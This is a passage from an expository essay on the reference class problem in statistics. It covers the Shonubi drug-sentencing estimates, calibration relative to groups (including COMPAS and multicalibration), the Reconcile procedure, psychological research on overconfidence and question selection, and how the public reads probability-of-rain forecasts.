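Averaging can also do badly for an unusual town, even with a weight that works well over all towns. Suppose the officer asked about a town where 40% of adults smoke. With a weight of 0.36 on a local survey of 25 people, the officer's estimate would average about 23%. Its expected squared error would be 0.029, three times that of the local survey alone.

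### The Shonubi case

A drug case in New York shows how much can depend on these choices. In December 1991, customs officers at John F. Kennedy Airport detained Charles Shonubi, who had flown in from Nigeria. Over two days he passed 103 balloons containing 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge, Jack Weinstein, found that Shonubi had made seven earlier smuggling trips undetected. Federal guidelines tied the sentence to the total quantity, including drugs he had not been charged over. The judge therefore had to estimate how much heroin Shonubi had carried on the earlier trips, though there was no record of the amounts.

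*United States v. Shonubi* (Newman, 1997), the second of two appeal rulings, describes several attempts to estimate how much heroin Shonubi smuggled over eight trips. The trial judge, Weinstein, first multiplied the 427.4 grams from the final trip by eight and sentenced him to 151 months in prison. After the appeals court sent the case back, Weinstein obtained records of 117 other Nigerian heroin swallowers arrested at the same airport in the same period, who had carried 432.1 grams on average. The government's expert had a computer draw seven of these amounts at random and add them up, 100,000 times over. He concluded there was a 75% probability that Shonubi's seven earlier trips came to more than 2,712.6 grams. Adding the final trip brings the total above three kilograms, where a higher penalty band began.

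The court's own panel of experts used the same records but thought that smugglers learn to swallow more with practice. One panel member packed a pound of powdered sugar into 103 balloons to get a sense of the task. The panel assumed that Shonubi had started with the smallest amount that any of the 117 smugglers had carried and worked up to 427.4 grams.

| Assumption about the earlier trips | Total for all eight trips |
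|---|---|
| Same amount as on the last trip | 3,419 g |
| Average of the 117 couriers | 3,452 g |
| Steady rise from the smallest courier's amount | 1,930 g |
| Slower rise from the same starting point | 1,479 g |
| Count only the trip in the conviction | 427 g |

Each side favoured the evidence that suited it. The prosecution relied on the 117 couriers. The defence's expert, Michael Finkelstein, argued that statistics about other people aren't specific evidence about Shonubi, which would leave only the final trip. He also pointed out that nobody had chosen the trips at random. Random choice had justified a chemist in weighing the heroin in four balloons to estimate the contents of all 103. But officers had caught all 117 couriers, whereas Shonubi's seven earlier trips had succeeded. If heavier loads make smugglers easier to catch, the couriers' average is too high for trips like his.

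Weinstein settled on a total of one to three kilograms and again sentenced Shonubi to 151 months. The appeals court required evidence of what Shonubi himself had done, such as his own records or admissions, so it threw out this sentence too. In his last opinion in the case, *United States v. Shonubi* (Weinstein 1997), Weinstein reduced the sentence to 97 months. He considered the shorter sentence just, but said that the appeals court's rule had no basis in the Federal Rules of Evidence, which generally admit any relevant evidence.

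### Whether statistics can settle the choice

Mark Colyvan, Helen Regan and Scott Ferson used the case in 2001 to argue that the estimate was unreliable, because Shonubi belonged to many classes and the statistics gave no reason to prefer the couriers. Franklin mentions one alternative, the toll collectors at the George Washington Bridge, where Shonubi had his day job. Presumably the average toll collector smuggles no heroin. But this class is easy to reject because it ignores that Shonubi was smuggling on all eight trips, which both courts accepted. Thorn also thinks that existing theories of direct inference can handle the example. Choosing between experienced couriers and beginners is harder, as is allowing for couriers who weren't caught, and the court had no separate figures for these groups.

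In 2007, Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo, two American scholars of evidence law, argued more generally that every attempt to put a number on the strength of a piece of evidence needs a reference class. In a passage that Cheng quotes, they say that the choice of class will be "the subject of argument and, ultimately, judgment". *From Theory into Practice* (Roberts, 2007) introduced a special journal issue in which they debated this with their critics. One critic, Nance (2007), denied in *The Reference Class Problem and Mathematical Models of Inference* that the problem rules out formal analysis. A witness can select a class and a jury can use the result. Nance also rejected the charge that researchers had assumed there was one correct class that could be found without judgement. The two sides may not disagree much. *Generalizations and Reference Classes* (Pardo and Allen, 2021) restates the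 pair's argument and considers when algorithmic tools are more or less useful.

Allen and Pardo are right that choosing a class always takes judgement, since someone has to say what the estimate is for. Once that is settled, data can show that one class does worse than another. Roth and Tolbert argue that this is always possible when two models disagree about enough people. Suppose one model gives a thousand people a 10% risk of a heart attack and another gives the same people 30%. If 280 of them have heart attacks, the first model was wrong about this group, and its makers can correct it. So two equally well-supported models can't go on disagreeing about a large share of the population. They can still disagree about a single person, such as Shonubi, because nobody will ever weigh the heroin from his earlier trips.

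Even an accurate statistic may be the wrong thing to act on. *The Specific Evidence Rule* discusses a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 paid, so each spectator is 50.1% likely to have got in without paying. If a court required only that a claim be more likely true than not, the organisers could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid. Better statistics about the crowd wouldn't remove the unfairness. The article concludes that whether to demand evidence about the individual is a political decision that reflects values such as personal autonomy.

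### What makes a choice defensible

A choice of reference class is defensible when the class fits the question and its purpose, accounts for relevant differences, and has adequate data. Whoever chooses it should do so before knowing what answer it will give, and should use the same class for similar questions.

Purpose has to come first, because the other conditions depend on it. A clinic in Ohio ordering nicotine patches and an official comparing continents could both ask, "What percentage of adults smoke?" The clinic needs a recent American figure, and the official needs one that covers the world. You can't tell from any amount of smoking data which of them is asking. Purpose also determines which errors matter most. Squared error penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally, but Weinstein deliberately used the low end of each range in one of his calculations, to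 favour the defendant.

Whether a class is relevant and whether it has enough data are mostly statistical questions. Agaku's figures of 24.1% for men and 13.9% for women show that sex is relevant to American tobacco use, whatever the estimate is for. Statisticians can also calculate the likely error of an estimate from 25 people. But how much error is acceptable depends on the estimate's purpose. An interval from 9% to 39% might be good enough to decide whether a town needs a larger survey.

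Choosing the reference class before seeing the figures makes it harder to pick one that gives a desired result. Suppose that the smoking rate is 14% everywhere in a state, and that a lawyer can search through twenty separate groups of 25 people. The chance that at least one group contains seven or more smokers, a rate of at least 28%, is about 65%. The lawyer could then present that group as the relevant class and report its figures truthfully. If the lawyer had to name the group before seeing any figures, the chance would be only 5%. The same problem arises when a grader sees a model's answer of 20% and then searches for a population in which 20% smoke.

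Using the same class for similar questions also guards against convenient choices, but people have to judge which questions are similar. Someone who uses American adults for smoking should normally use them for drinking too, or a comparison of the two habits will mean little. A question about malaria deaths is probably about a different part of the world. Consistency alone doesn't make a class suitable, since someone who used figures for Luxembourg every time would be consistent but would usually give wrong answers.

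Several classes can meet all these conditions, so a defensible choice can still differ from what the asker meant. The worldwide rate of adult tobacco use, 19.5%, is a reasonable answer to "What percentage of adults smoke?" and is based on many national surveys. But an American who wanted the U.S. cigarette smoking rate would be left with a number about ten points too high unless the answer specified which adults it covered.

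## Calibration holds only relative to a class

People who grade forecasts have to choose classes too. One dry day doesn't show whether a 30% chance of rain was a good forecast, so graders check calibration across many forecasts. The result can depend on which forecasts they group together.

### Calibration for probabilities and intervals

Suppose a forecaster gives each case *X* a probability *f*(*X*) that some event will happen, and let *Y* be 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. On the usual definition, which appears in *CalArena* (2026), a benchmark of methods for improving calibration, the forecaster is calibrated if

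$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=p)=p \quad \text{for every } p.$$

If forecasts are calibrated, the event happens in 80% of the cases with a forecast of 0.8, in 10% of those with a forecast of 0.1, and so on. These percentages are averages over some population of cases and don't have to hold for any particular case, as *Adaptive Cumulative Mass Calibration with Conformal Prediction* (2025) points out.

Höltgen makes the choice of population explicit by defining calibration for a finite set of predictions. Forecasts *p*₁ to *p*<sub>d</sub> are calibrated on a set of events if they add up to the number of events that happen:

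$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i=\sum_{i=1}^{d} y_i.$$

The usual definition of calibration requires the average forecast to match how often the event happens in every set of cases with the same forecast. Höltgen allows this requirement to be applied to any set of cases, so the same forecasts can be calibrated on one set and not on another.

The definition for intervals is similar. Let *Q* be a set of questions, and let *θ*<sub>q</sub> be the true value for question *q*. A forecaster who gives 90% intervals from *L*<sub>q</sub> to *U*<sub>q</sub> is calibrated on *Q* if

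$$\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}[L_q\le\theta_q\le U_q]=0.9,$$

where **1**[·] equals 1 if the interval contains the true value and 0 otherwise. Graders have to allow for chance. On 100 independent questions, a calibrated forecaster's intervals would usually contain between 84 and 96 of the true values.

A good overall result can hide errors in both directions. Suppose half the questions are about the United States, where 98% of a model's 90% intervals contain the true value, and half are about other countries, where 82% do. The overall rate is 90%, but the American intervals are too wide and the others are too narrow.

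### One forecast for everyone

Suppose a forecaster gives each of 1,000 people a 0.3 probability of catching an illness. In the first half, 50 people out of 500 catch it, and in the second half, 250 do. That makes 300 in total, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated for the whole population. But the rates in the two halves are 0.1 and 0.5, so the forecasts are 0.2 too high for the first half and 0.2 too low for the second.

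Höltgen's umbrella example helps show when this matters. Suppose that carrying an umbrella on a dry day causes one unit of annoyance and getting caught in the rain without one causes three. Carrying it is then worthwhile when the chance of rain is above 25%. If it rains on 10% of summer days and 50% of winter days, a forecast of 30% every day is calibrated over a year with equal numbers of each. Someone who relies on it will always carry an umbrella, and their annoyance will average 0.7 units per day, as the forecast implies. With a separate forecast for each season, they would leave the umbrella at home in summer, and the average would fall to 0.4. Calibration over the whole year lets them predict how much annoyance a policy will cause, but not find the policy that causes the least.

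The Brier score, the average squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, does distinguish the two forecasters. Lower is better, and in the illness example a forecast of 0.3 for everyone scores 0.21, while separate forecasts of 0.1 and 0.5 score 0.17. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe.

Language models' calibration also varies between groups of questions. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), which covered eight families of models and more than 100 languages, found that calibration differed systematically between English and other languages. A single calibration figure therefore depends partly on the share of test questions in English.

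### Whether equal scores mean the same thing

The choice of groups is central to a dispute about software such as COMPAS, which American criminal courts use to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend. *Identity and the Limits of Fair Assessment* (Stewart, 2022) recounts the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida. Among people who did not reoffend, black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a high score. The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score corresponded to roughly the same rate of rearrest in both groups. This property is called calibration within groups, and many scholars describe it by saying that equal scores "mean the same thing" whichever group a person belongs to.

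In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu (2024) argues that this description assumes a solution to the reference class problem. In Hu's main example, a program gives a score of 8, meaning 80%, to people in eight groups of equal size. The table shows how many people in each group had the outcome.

| People with a score of 8 | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% |
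| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% |

Each row averages 80%, so the scores are calibrated by race, by age and by the two combined. But Emily is a white woman aged 20, and among people with this score, only 67.5% of women, 65% of white women and 70% of white women aged 20 have the outcome. Calibration by race and age doesn't determine which of these figures applies to Emily.

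Hu's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Everyone belongs to many groups.
2. Unless its predictions are perfect, a program that is calibrated within some groups is miscalibrated within others.
3. Calibration within a group shows what a score means for one of its members only if that group is the right reference class for that person.
4. Calibration doesn't show which class is the right one.

So two people with equal scores may have different probabilities of the outcome, even if the scores are calibrated within some of their groups. Hu adds that a method for finding the right class wouldn't justify the usual description of calibration, because anyone who had such a method could look up each person's probability directly and wouldn't need a guarantee about what scores mean.

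Hu supports the second premise by considering the people the program got wrong, a group on which it is bound to be miscalibrated. Stewart proves formally that a program can be calibrated for every way of dividing up a population only if it gives 1 to everyone who has the outcome and 0 to everyone else. Even if scores only have to be within 0.05 of the observed rate in every group, each score must still be within 0.05 of the person's actual outcome, because a group can have just one member.

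This makes the premise true but less damaging than it sounds. Someone who gives every toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is miscalibrated on the tosses that land heads. That isn't a fault in the forecasts, because nobody could have picked out those tosses beforehand. The group is defined by its outcome, like the class of dachshunds that die young. Imperfect forecasts can be calibrated on every group that people can identify in advance.

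Hu's argument doesn't need gerrymandered groups, though, since Emily's sex is an ordinary fact about her. In a starker example from Stewart, everyone in a population of four gets a score of 0.5. The black man and the white woman have the outcome, while the white man and the black woman don't. The scores are calibrated by race and by sex, but wrong by 0.5 for every combination of the two.

Hu considers two replies. The first is that the claim about meaning applies only to groups, so that women's scores on average mean the same as men's. Hu answers that a "woman score" doesn't exist apart from the scores of individual women, and that a correct average does little for a woman whose own score is wrong. The second comes from the philosopher Brian Hedden, who focuses on unfairness to people because of their group membership and thinks calibration may be needed to prevent it. Hu answers that a program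 combining many features doesn't treat Emily as a white person or as a woman, and that statistics alone can't show that her membership of one group caused a bad score.

A better defence makes the claim relative to what a judge knows. If a judge sees only a defendant's score and race, and the scores are calibrated within races, then race gives the judge no reason to depart from the score. This guarantee is useful, and it doesn't require race to be anyone's correct reference class. Höltgen's account supports it, because a court that releases everyone with a score below some threshold can use calibrated scores to predict how many of them will reoffend. But once the judge learns that Emily is a woman, the guarantee no longer applies to her. Hu anticipates part of this defence and objects that a lack of information may force a judge to use a class without making it a good one. The defence therefore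 works for policies, but anyone who uses it must give up the claim that the score means the same for Emily as for everyone else.

A score can also mean the same thing in every group without being calibrated. If, in every racial group, half the people with a score of 0.8 reoffend, the score means the same thing in each group but is much too high in all of them.

### Calibration on many groups at once

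An obvious response to Emily's case is to require calibration for women too. Ursula Hébert-Johnson and three colleagues developed this idea in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) and called it multicalibration. In Roth and Tolbert's version, a model *f* is multicalibrated for a collection of classes if, for every class *S* in the collection,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}[f(e)\mid e\in S]-\mathbb{E}[F(e)\mid e\in S]\,\big|\le\epsilon.$$

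Here *F*(*e*) is 1 if person *e* has the outcome and 0 otherwise, and *ε* is the allowed error. So the average prediction in each class must be close to the actual rate. The classes can overlap, and some can depend on the model's own predictions, such as the class of everyone with a prediction of 0.2.

To make a model multicalibrated, one looks for a class where the average prediction is off by more than *ε* and adds the gap to every prediction in that class. If the class makes up a share *μ* of the population and the gap is Δ, this lowers the Brier score by *μ*Δ². In the illness example, correcting each half lowers the score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02, so correcting both takes it from 0.21 to 0.17. Correcting one class can create an error in an overlapping class, so some classes may need several corrections. But each correction lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, and the score can't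 fall below zero, so the process must end.

Hébert-Johnson and her colleagues showed that a predictor can be calibrated on every class in a collection at once, provided the classes are large. The amount of data needed grows slowly with the number of classes, but much faster as the smallest class shrinks. Someone also has to choose the classes. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) applies this method to scores that predict whether a language model's answer is correct, using groups of prompts such as those on a single topic. If medicine is one of the topics, the scores will be about right on average for medical questions but could still be too high for questions about children's doses.

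Two models that are multicalibrated on the same classes can still disagree. In Hu's example, one model could give everyone 80%, and another could give men 92.5% and women 67.5%. Both would be calibrated by race and by age, but their estimates would differ by 12.5 points for every person.

### Making two models agree

Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, 2023) use such disagreements to find classes that the original collection left out. Their procedure, Reconcile, starts with two models and two thresholds. Two predictions for the same person count as a disagreement if they are at least *ε* apart, and disagreement becomes unacceptable when it affects a share *α* of people.

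1. Find everyone for whom the two predictions differ by more than *ε*. If they make up less than *α* of the population, stop.
2. Divide these people into those for whom model A's prediction is higher and those for whom model B's is.
3. In each part, compare both models' average predictions with the share of people who actually had the outcome.
4. Find the largest error, taking account of both the size of the gap and the number of people. Add that gap to the model's predictions for that part.
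5. Repeat with the corrected models.

In each part that contains anyone, the two models' average predictions differ by more than *ε*, so the actual rate can't be within *ε*/2 of both, and at least one model must be wrong. At least one part contains *α*/2 or more of the population. Each correction therefore lowers one model's Brier score by at least *α*/2 × (*ε*/2)² = *αε*²/8, or half that after the rounding in the published procedure.

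Suppose model A gives everyone in the illness example a probability of 0.3, while model B gives 0.1 to one half and 0.4 to the other. With *ε* set to 0.05, their estimates agree after three corrections.

| | A, low-risk half | A, high-risk half | B, low-risk half | B, high-risk half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After one correction | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| After two | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
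| After three | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Actual rate | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The theorem guarantees that the final models disagree about less than *α* of the population and that neither has a worse Brier score than it started with. The number of corrections is at most

$$\big(B_A+B_B\big)\cdot\frac{16}{\alpha\epsilon^2},$$

where *B*<sub>A</sub> and *B*<sub>B</sub> are the initial Brier scores. With a random sample instead of the whole population, the guarantees hold with high probability, apart from errors that shrink as the sample grows. The sample has to be new data that neither model was trained on. Its size doesn't depend on how complicated the models are or how much they record about each person, but halving *α* multiplies the number of people needed by about eight.

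Agreement doesn't make the models right. If both had given everyone 0.3, Reconcile would have stopped immediately, leaving both wrong by 0.2 in each half. Roth and colleagues illustrate this with a place where it rains on half of all days. Perhaps every day had a 50% chance of rain, or perhaps God decided in advance which days would be wet. The record of past rain would look the same either way.

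The guarantee is also weak for small groups. For a group that makes up a share *μ* of the population, the final models' average predictions can differ by up to *α*/*μ* + *ε*. If *α* and *ε* are both 0.01, the limit is 11 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and there is no useful limit for one that makes up 1%. When the models still disagree about someone, Roth and colleagues suggest asking a panel of experts or using whichever prediction favours the person. Using the favourable prediction makes sense for parole, but it is less helpful to a patient deciding whether to have surgery, who needs an accurate number.

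For underspecified questions, the theorem's most important assumption is that both sides agree on the population and the outcome. Suppose one model predicts whether Americans smoke cigarettes, and another whether they use any tobacco product. Their predictions will differ for millions of people, but both models could be accurate. Running Reconcile with data on cigarettes would "correct" the tobacco model until it predicted cigarette smoking. The procedure can reduce estimation error once the class is settled, but it can't detect that two models are using different classes.

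*Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) applied Reconcile to five standard real-world datasets, including COMPAS and German credit records, to choose between competing models and to reduce their disagreements.

### Many people and one person

Roth and Tolbert use this result to separate the reference class problem for an individual from the problem "at scale". They imagine a hospital that sends nurses to visit the patients most likely to be readmitted. If each patient's probability depends on an arbitrary choice of class, two equally accurate models might give the highest probabilities to largely different patients, and the hospital would have no good reason to prefer either model. With Reconcile, the hospital can correct the models instead of choosing between them.

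They also estimate that making two fairly accurate models agree to within 0.05 for 95% of patients would take 800 corrections and at most 34,000 patient records. These figures leave out constant factors and could be much too low. With the same settings, the formula in the 2023 paper allows up to 25,600 corrections. A computer could still make that many corrections quickly, but a small hospital might not have enough records.

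None of this solves the problem for one person. Roth and Tolbert discuss another version of the rodeo, in which only 10 of the 1,000 spectators paid. Nine of the ten Boy Scouts and two of the three Canadians paid, and Alfred is the only Canadian Scout. The chance that he got in without paying is 99% based on all spectators, 10% based on the Scouts and 33% based on the Canadians.

The exact counts show that Alfred paid. If he hadn't, the nine other Scouts and the two other Canadians would all have paid, making eleven people, but only ten did. If the total had been eleven, he could have paid or not, and there would be no other Canadian Scouts to compare him with. Reconcile wouldn't help either, because it needs a large group of people about whom the models disagree.

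### What counts as a calibration failure

Many questions people ask language models are about groups, such as the share of adults who smoke, so Alfred's problem doesn't arise. But an underspecified question has no single true value. Höltgen notes that even a rain forecast depends on how much rain counts as rain and where it is measured, but sets these choices aside as separate from the method of prediction.

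Suppose a model assigns an 80% probability to the claim that more than 15% of adults smoke. The claim is true if it refers to tobacco use worldwide in 2024 (19.5%) and false if it refers to cigarette smoking in the United States in 2025 (9.1%). Until someone specifies the class, a grader can't mark the claim true or false, and so can't check whether claims the model gives 80% are true 80% of the time.

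The same is true of intervals. Suppose a model gives 90% intervals for 100 underspecified questions. One grader compares them with American figures and finds that 60 contain the true value. Another uses world figures and finds that 90 do. Both counts are correct. The intervals were much too narrow if the model was estimating American figures, but well calibrated if it was estimating world figures, in which case the first grader's low count reflects a class mismatch.

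A similar problem affects a common way of measuring a model's confidence, which is to ask it the same question several times and treat agreement between its answers as a sign of confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) shows that this method can fail when a question has several correct answers. In one illustration, a model's estimated confidence falls to 0.3 because it gives different correct answers, even though it is no less accurate. A model that sometimes gave the American smoking rate and sometimes the world rate would also get a lower confidence estimate, even if both figures were exactly right.

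A stated-class question specifies the population, place, year and definition, so its true value is unambiguous. If a model's 90% intervals contain the true value for only 60 of 100 such questions, the model is miscalibrated on those questions. It could still be well calibrated on a different set, so the grader also has to say which questions the result covers.

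## How the choice of questions can create apparent overconfidence

A poor calibration result can mean that a forecaster has bad judgement, or that the test contained an odd sample of questions. Psychologists have argued about these explanations since the 1980s. In a typical experiment, participants choose between two answers to a question, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and then state their confidence, from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. Their overconfidence is their average confidence minus the percentage they got right.

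In most of these experiments, people were more confident than accurate. The gap was wider for harder questions, and people were often underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Many researchers blamed faults in thinking, such as searching memory for reasons to support an answer already chosen.

### Cues that work in a familiar class

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, proposed that people judge their own knowledge well when the questions are a fair sample from a class they know. Their theory describes how someone quickly decides whether Heidelberg or Bonn is larger:

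1. The person tries to answer from memory. Someone who remembers that Bonn has over 290,000 inhabitants and Heidelberg under 200,000 chooses Bonn with 100% confidence.
2. If that fails, the person thinks of a reference class that contains both cities, such as all German cities.
3. The person looks for a cue, a fact that tends to go with size in that class. One cue is having a team in the Bundesliga, Germany's top football league.
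4. If the cue doesn't separate the two cities, perhaps because neither has a team, the person tries another.
5. The first cue that does separate them determines both the answer and the confidence. If no cue works, the person guesses and reports 50%.

Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, the football cue was right 91% of the time in pairs where only one city had a team. Someone who has learned this rate from experience will be 91% confident, and will be right 91% of the time if the pairs are a fair sample.

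But people who write quizzes like surprising questions. They might ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, because almost everyone wrongly says New York. They are unlikely to ask about Berlin and Rome. Let *v* be how often a cue is right in the whole class, and suppose that a quiz writer is *k* times as likely to include a pair for which it is wrong. The share of correct answers on the quiz is then

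$$\frac{v}{v+k(1-v)}.$$

With *v* = 0.91 and *k* = 3, this is 77%. The person is still 91% confident and so appears overconfident by 14 points, even though the cue is exactly as reliable in the class as they think. A language model could appear overconfident for the same reason if the makers of a test kept mostly questions that earlier models got wrong.

### Selected questions and random pairs

To test the theory, Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants and asked 80 students about all 300 pairs. The same students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether Buddha or Aristotle was born first. A second experiment used 97 new students and a new random draw of cities.

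| Questions | Average confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, first experiment | 66.7% | 52.9% | 13.8 points |
| Random city pairs, first experiment | 70.8% | 71.7% | −0.9 points |
| General knowledge, second experiment | 71.6% | 56.2% | 15.4 points |
| Random city pairs, second experiment | 78.1% | 75.3% | 2.8 points |

In the first experiment, the researchers warned half of the students that people tend to be overconfident, but this made no difference.

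The students also estimated how many of their last 50 answers were correct. In the first experiment, they underestimated by about one answer on average for general knowledge, but by about nine for the cities. The theory explains this by a change of reference class. A question about Bonn makes people think of German cities, while a question about their score makes them think of earlier tests, where more of the questions were tricky. In the second experiment, 67 students thought that some of the answers they had marked as 100% certain were wrong. Most explained that they had been sure of each answer, but expected a few to be wrong and didn't know which.

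The difference in subject between city sizes and general knowledge might have explained the results, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked out 50 city questions as hard as the general-knowledge ones, and found similar overconfidence. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they chose the city questions by how many students had got them wrong, and almost anyone would look overconfident on questions chosen that way.

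Peter Juslin, a Swedish psychologist who had independently developed a similar theory, tested it in 1994. He attributed overconfidence to the informal way experimenters pick questions from almanacs. When he sampled questions at random, he also found almost no overconfidence, and participants answered between 70% and 80% of the questions correctly.

### Hard questions and random error

The random questions were also much easier than the selected ones, so the hard-easy effect alone could explain these results. Brenner, Koehler and colleagues argued in *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (1996) that difficulty was the main cause. They cited an experiment in which Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky showed participants random pairs of American states and asked which state had more people. Participants were 75% confident on average and right 68% of the time, and they were more overconfident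 on harder questions.

Brenner and colleagues also cited a summary in which Juslin's own group covered about 25 sets of results, all with random questions. On average, participants were well calibrated. But they were overconfident in all five sets with at most 65% correct answers, by 7 points on average, and underconfident in all four sets with more than 78% correct, by 5 points. Harvey (1997) also concluded in a review that some overconfidence remained with representative questions.

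Another explanation is random error in the confidence ratings. According to Sieck (2007), models of this kind usually assume that people have a perfectly calibrated inner sense of confidence, and add noise when people report it. Suppose someone is 75% sure of every answer and right 75% of the time, but writes down 65%, 75% or 85% at random. They will seem overconfident when they write 85% and underconfident when they write 65%.

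Brenner and colleagues replied that this doesn't affect average confidence minus average accuracy, which is still zero in the example. They are right about the middle of the scale, but at the ends errors can only go one way. Someone who is guessing can't report less than 50%, so if they write 50% half the time and 60% the other half, they will be overconfident by 5 points on average without misjudging anything. Noise also lowers the reported confidence of people who are certain and correct, which makes them look underconfident on easy questions.

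Chance also affects the score because overconfidence is calculated by subtracting accuracy from confidence. If participants happen to do badly on one sample of questions, the questions will look harder and the participants more overconfident. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, derived the mathematical conditions for the hard-easy effect and concluded that judges of all types show it in almost all cases. The effect alone is therefore poor evidence of a fault in thinking.

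### What a larger comparison found

*Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) compared 95 sets of results with selected questions and 35 with random ones. Average confidence was 73% for both kinds. Accuracy was 64% for the selected questions, an overconfidence of 9 points, and 72% for the random ones, an overconfidence of 1 point. The theory predicts this difference if quiz writers favour misleading questions, since the participants don't know about the selection and have no reason to be less confident.

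Juslin and colleagues still found a difference, though a smaller one, when they compared equally hard sets of selected and random questions. With 65% of answers correct, overconfidence was 10 points for selected questions and 5 points for random ones. Selection therefore matters in addition to difficulty, but it doesn't explain all of the overconfidence.

Juslin and colleagues then reanalysed 17 random sets from their own laboratory. In the original data, overconfidence fell by 0.63 points for each extra point of accuracy. Correcting for the ends of the scale and for chance differences in accuracy reduced this to 0.20, which was not significantly different from zero. They admit that the two corrections depend on assumptions whose errors could add up. About half of the 35 random sets also came from their laboratory, which had developed one of the theories under test.

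Hoffrage (2011), in *Recognition judgments and the performance of the recognition heuristic*, separated difficulty from selection more directly by having a hundred students compare random pairs of famous people. They got 57.1% right when asked who had lived longer and 73.5% when asked who was born earlier. They were overconfident by 5.2 and 3.3 points, respectively, so a large difference in difficulty made only a small difference to overconfidence.

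For general-knowledge questions with two answers, selection and statistical effects can account for most of the overconfidence that psychologists once attributed to faulty thinking. This doesn't hold for every task. Juslin and colleagues note that people are more overconfident when they give ranges for unknown quantities. They attribute most of this to random error but accept that a modest bias remains. Moore and Healy (2008), in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, also warn against treating all overconfidence as one thing. People can overestimate their own score, rank themselves too high among others, or be too sure that their beliefs are accurate, and these errors may have different causes.

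### A random sample of what?

Brenner and colleagues also objected that nobody knows how to define the population of questions to sample from. Hoffrage showed how much this can matter by asking Austrian students to compare random pairs of American cities. One group saw pairs from the 75 largest, all with more than 200,000 inhabitants. They were 70.7% confident on average and 72.3% correct. Another group saw pairs from the 32 largest, all with more than 400,000. They were 73.6% confident but only 61.5% correct.

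Each group had only ten students, but the same pattern appeared in four other groups, for which Hoffrage adjusted the mix of familiar and unfamiliar cities. Large cities are harder to rank because they are closer together in the ranking, but their names are more familiar, which probably made the students more confident. Both sets of pairs were drawn at random, and neither cut-off is obviously the natural one, yet the students looked well calibrated on one set and overconfident by 12 points on the other.

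Hoffrage and Hertwig, who support random sampling, call defining the reference class a key difficulty for the method in *Which World Should Be Represented in Representative Design?*. They describe a study by the psychologist Egon Brunswik, who had argued for such sampling in the 1940s. He interrupted a student at random moments in her day and had her estimate the sizes of things around her, which gave him a sample of what she actually encountered. For a language model, the closest equivalent might be a random sample of the questions people ask it.

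Even if the questions were a representative sample, people wouldn't be well calibrated on every kind of question. Koriat (2018) found support for the view that confidence is adapted to the natural environment, but also found that confidence is a misleading sign of accuracy on questions most people get wrong.

### "A 30% chance of rain"

Forecasters and their audience can also have different reference classes in mind. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow*, Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues (2005) asked 750 people in five cities what such a forecast meant. They could choose between rain for 30% of the time, in 30% of the region, or on 30% of days like tomorrow.

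Forecasters mean days: when conditions are like today's, at least a small amount of rain falls the next day in three cases out of ten. About two-thirds of the people in New York chose days, about a quarter chose time, and a few chose region. In Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens, only between a fifth and a third chose days, and time was the most popular answer. People in all four cities also picked days most often as the least appropriate answer. A few respondents suggested other classes, for instance that three out of ten meteorologists expected rain.

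Suppose forecasters announce a 30% chance of rain on each of 100 days, and it rains for three hours on 30 of them. The forecasts are perfectly calibrated for days. But it rained for only 90 of the 2,400 hours, or just under 4% of the time. A listener who thought the 30% referred to time would conclude that the forecasters had greatly exaggerated, and better forecasts of rainy days would not correct that impression.

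Weather services have sometimes added to the confusion. On its website, the Dutch meteorological institute explained a probability of 30% to 70% as both "possible" and "in some places", which mixes up how likely rain is with how widely it will fall. According to Gigerenzer and colleagues, meteorologists don't always agree on a definition either, although they check their forecasts more consistently, by counting days. Connecticut Public (2014) interviewed a social scientist who studied how the public understands forecasts for the US National Weather Service, and she wasn't sure herself how to interpret a 20% chance of rain.

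The same misunderstanding can affect medical advice. Gigerenzer and colleagues describe a psychiatrist who told patients that the antidepressant Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five of every ten patients would have one, but many patients thought something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters.

### Which base rate people should use

Similar disagreements arise over base-rate neglect, the tendency to judge a case by its details and give too little weight to how common each outcome is. In a well-known example, people read about a shy, tidy man and think he is more likely to be a librarian than a farmer, even though there are many more farmers. *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (Gigerenzer, 1991) lists base-rate neglect among supposed errors that don't violate probability theory.

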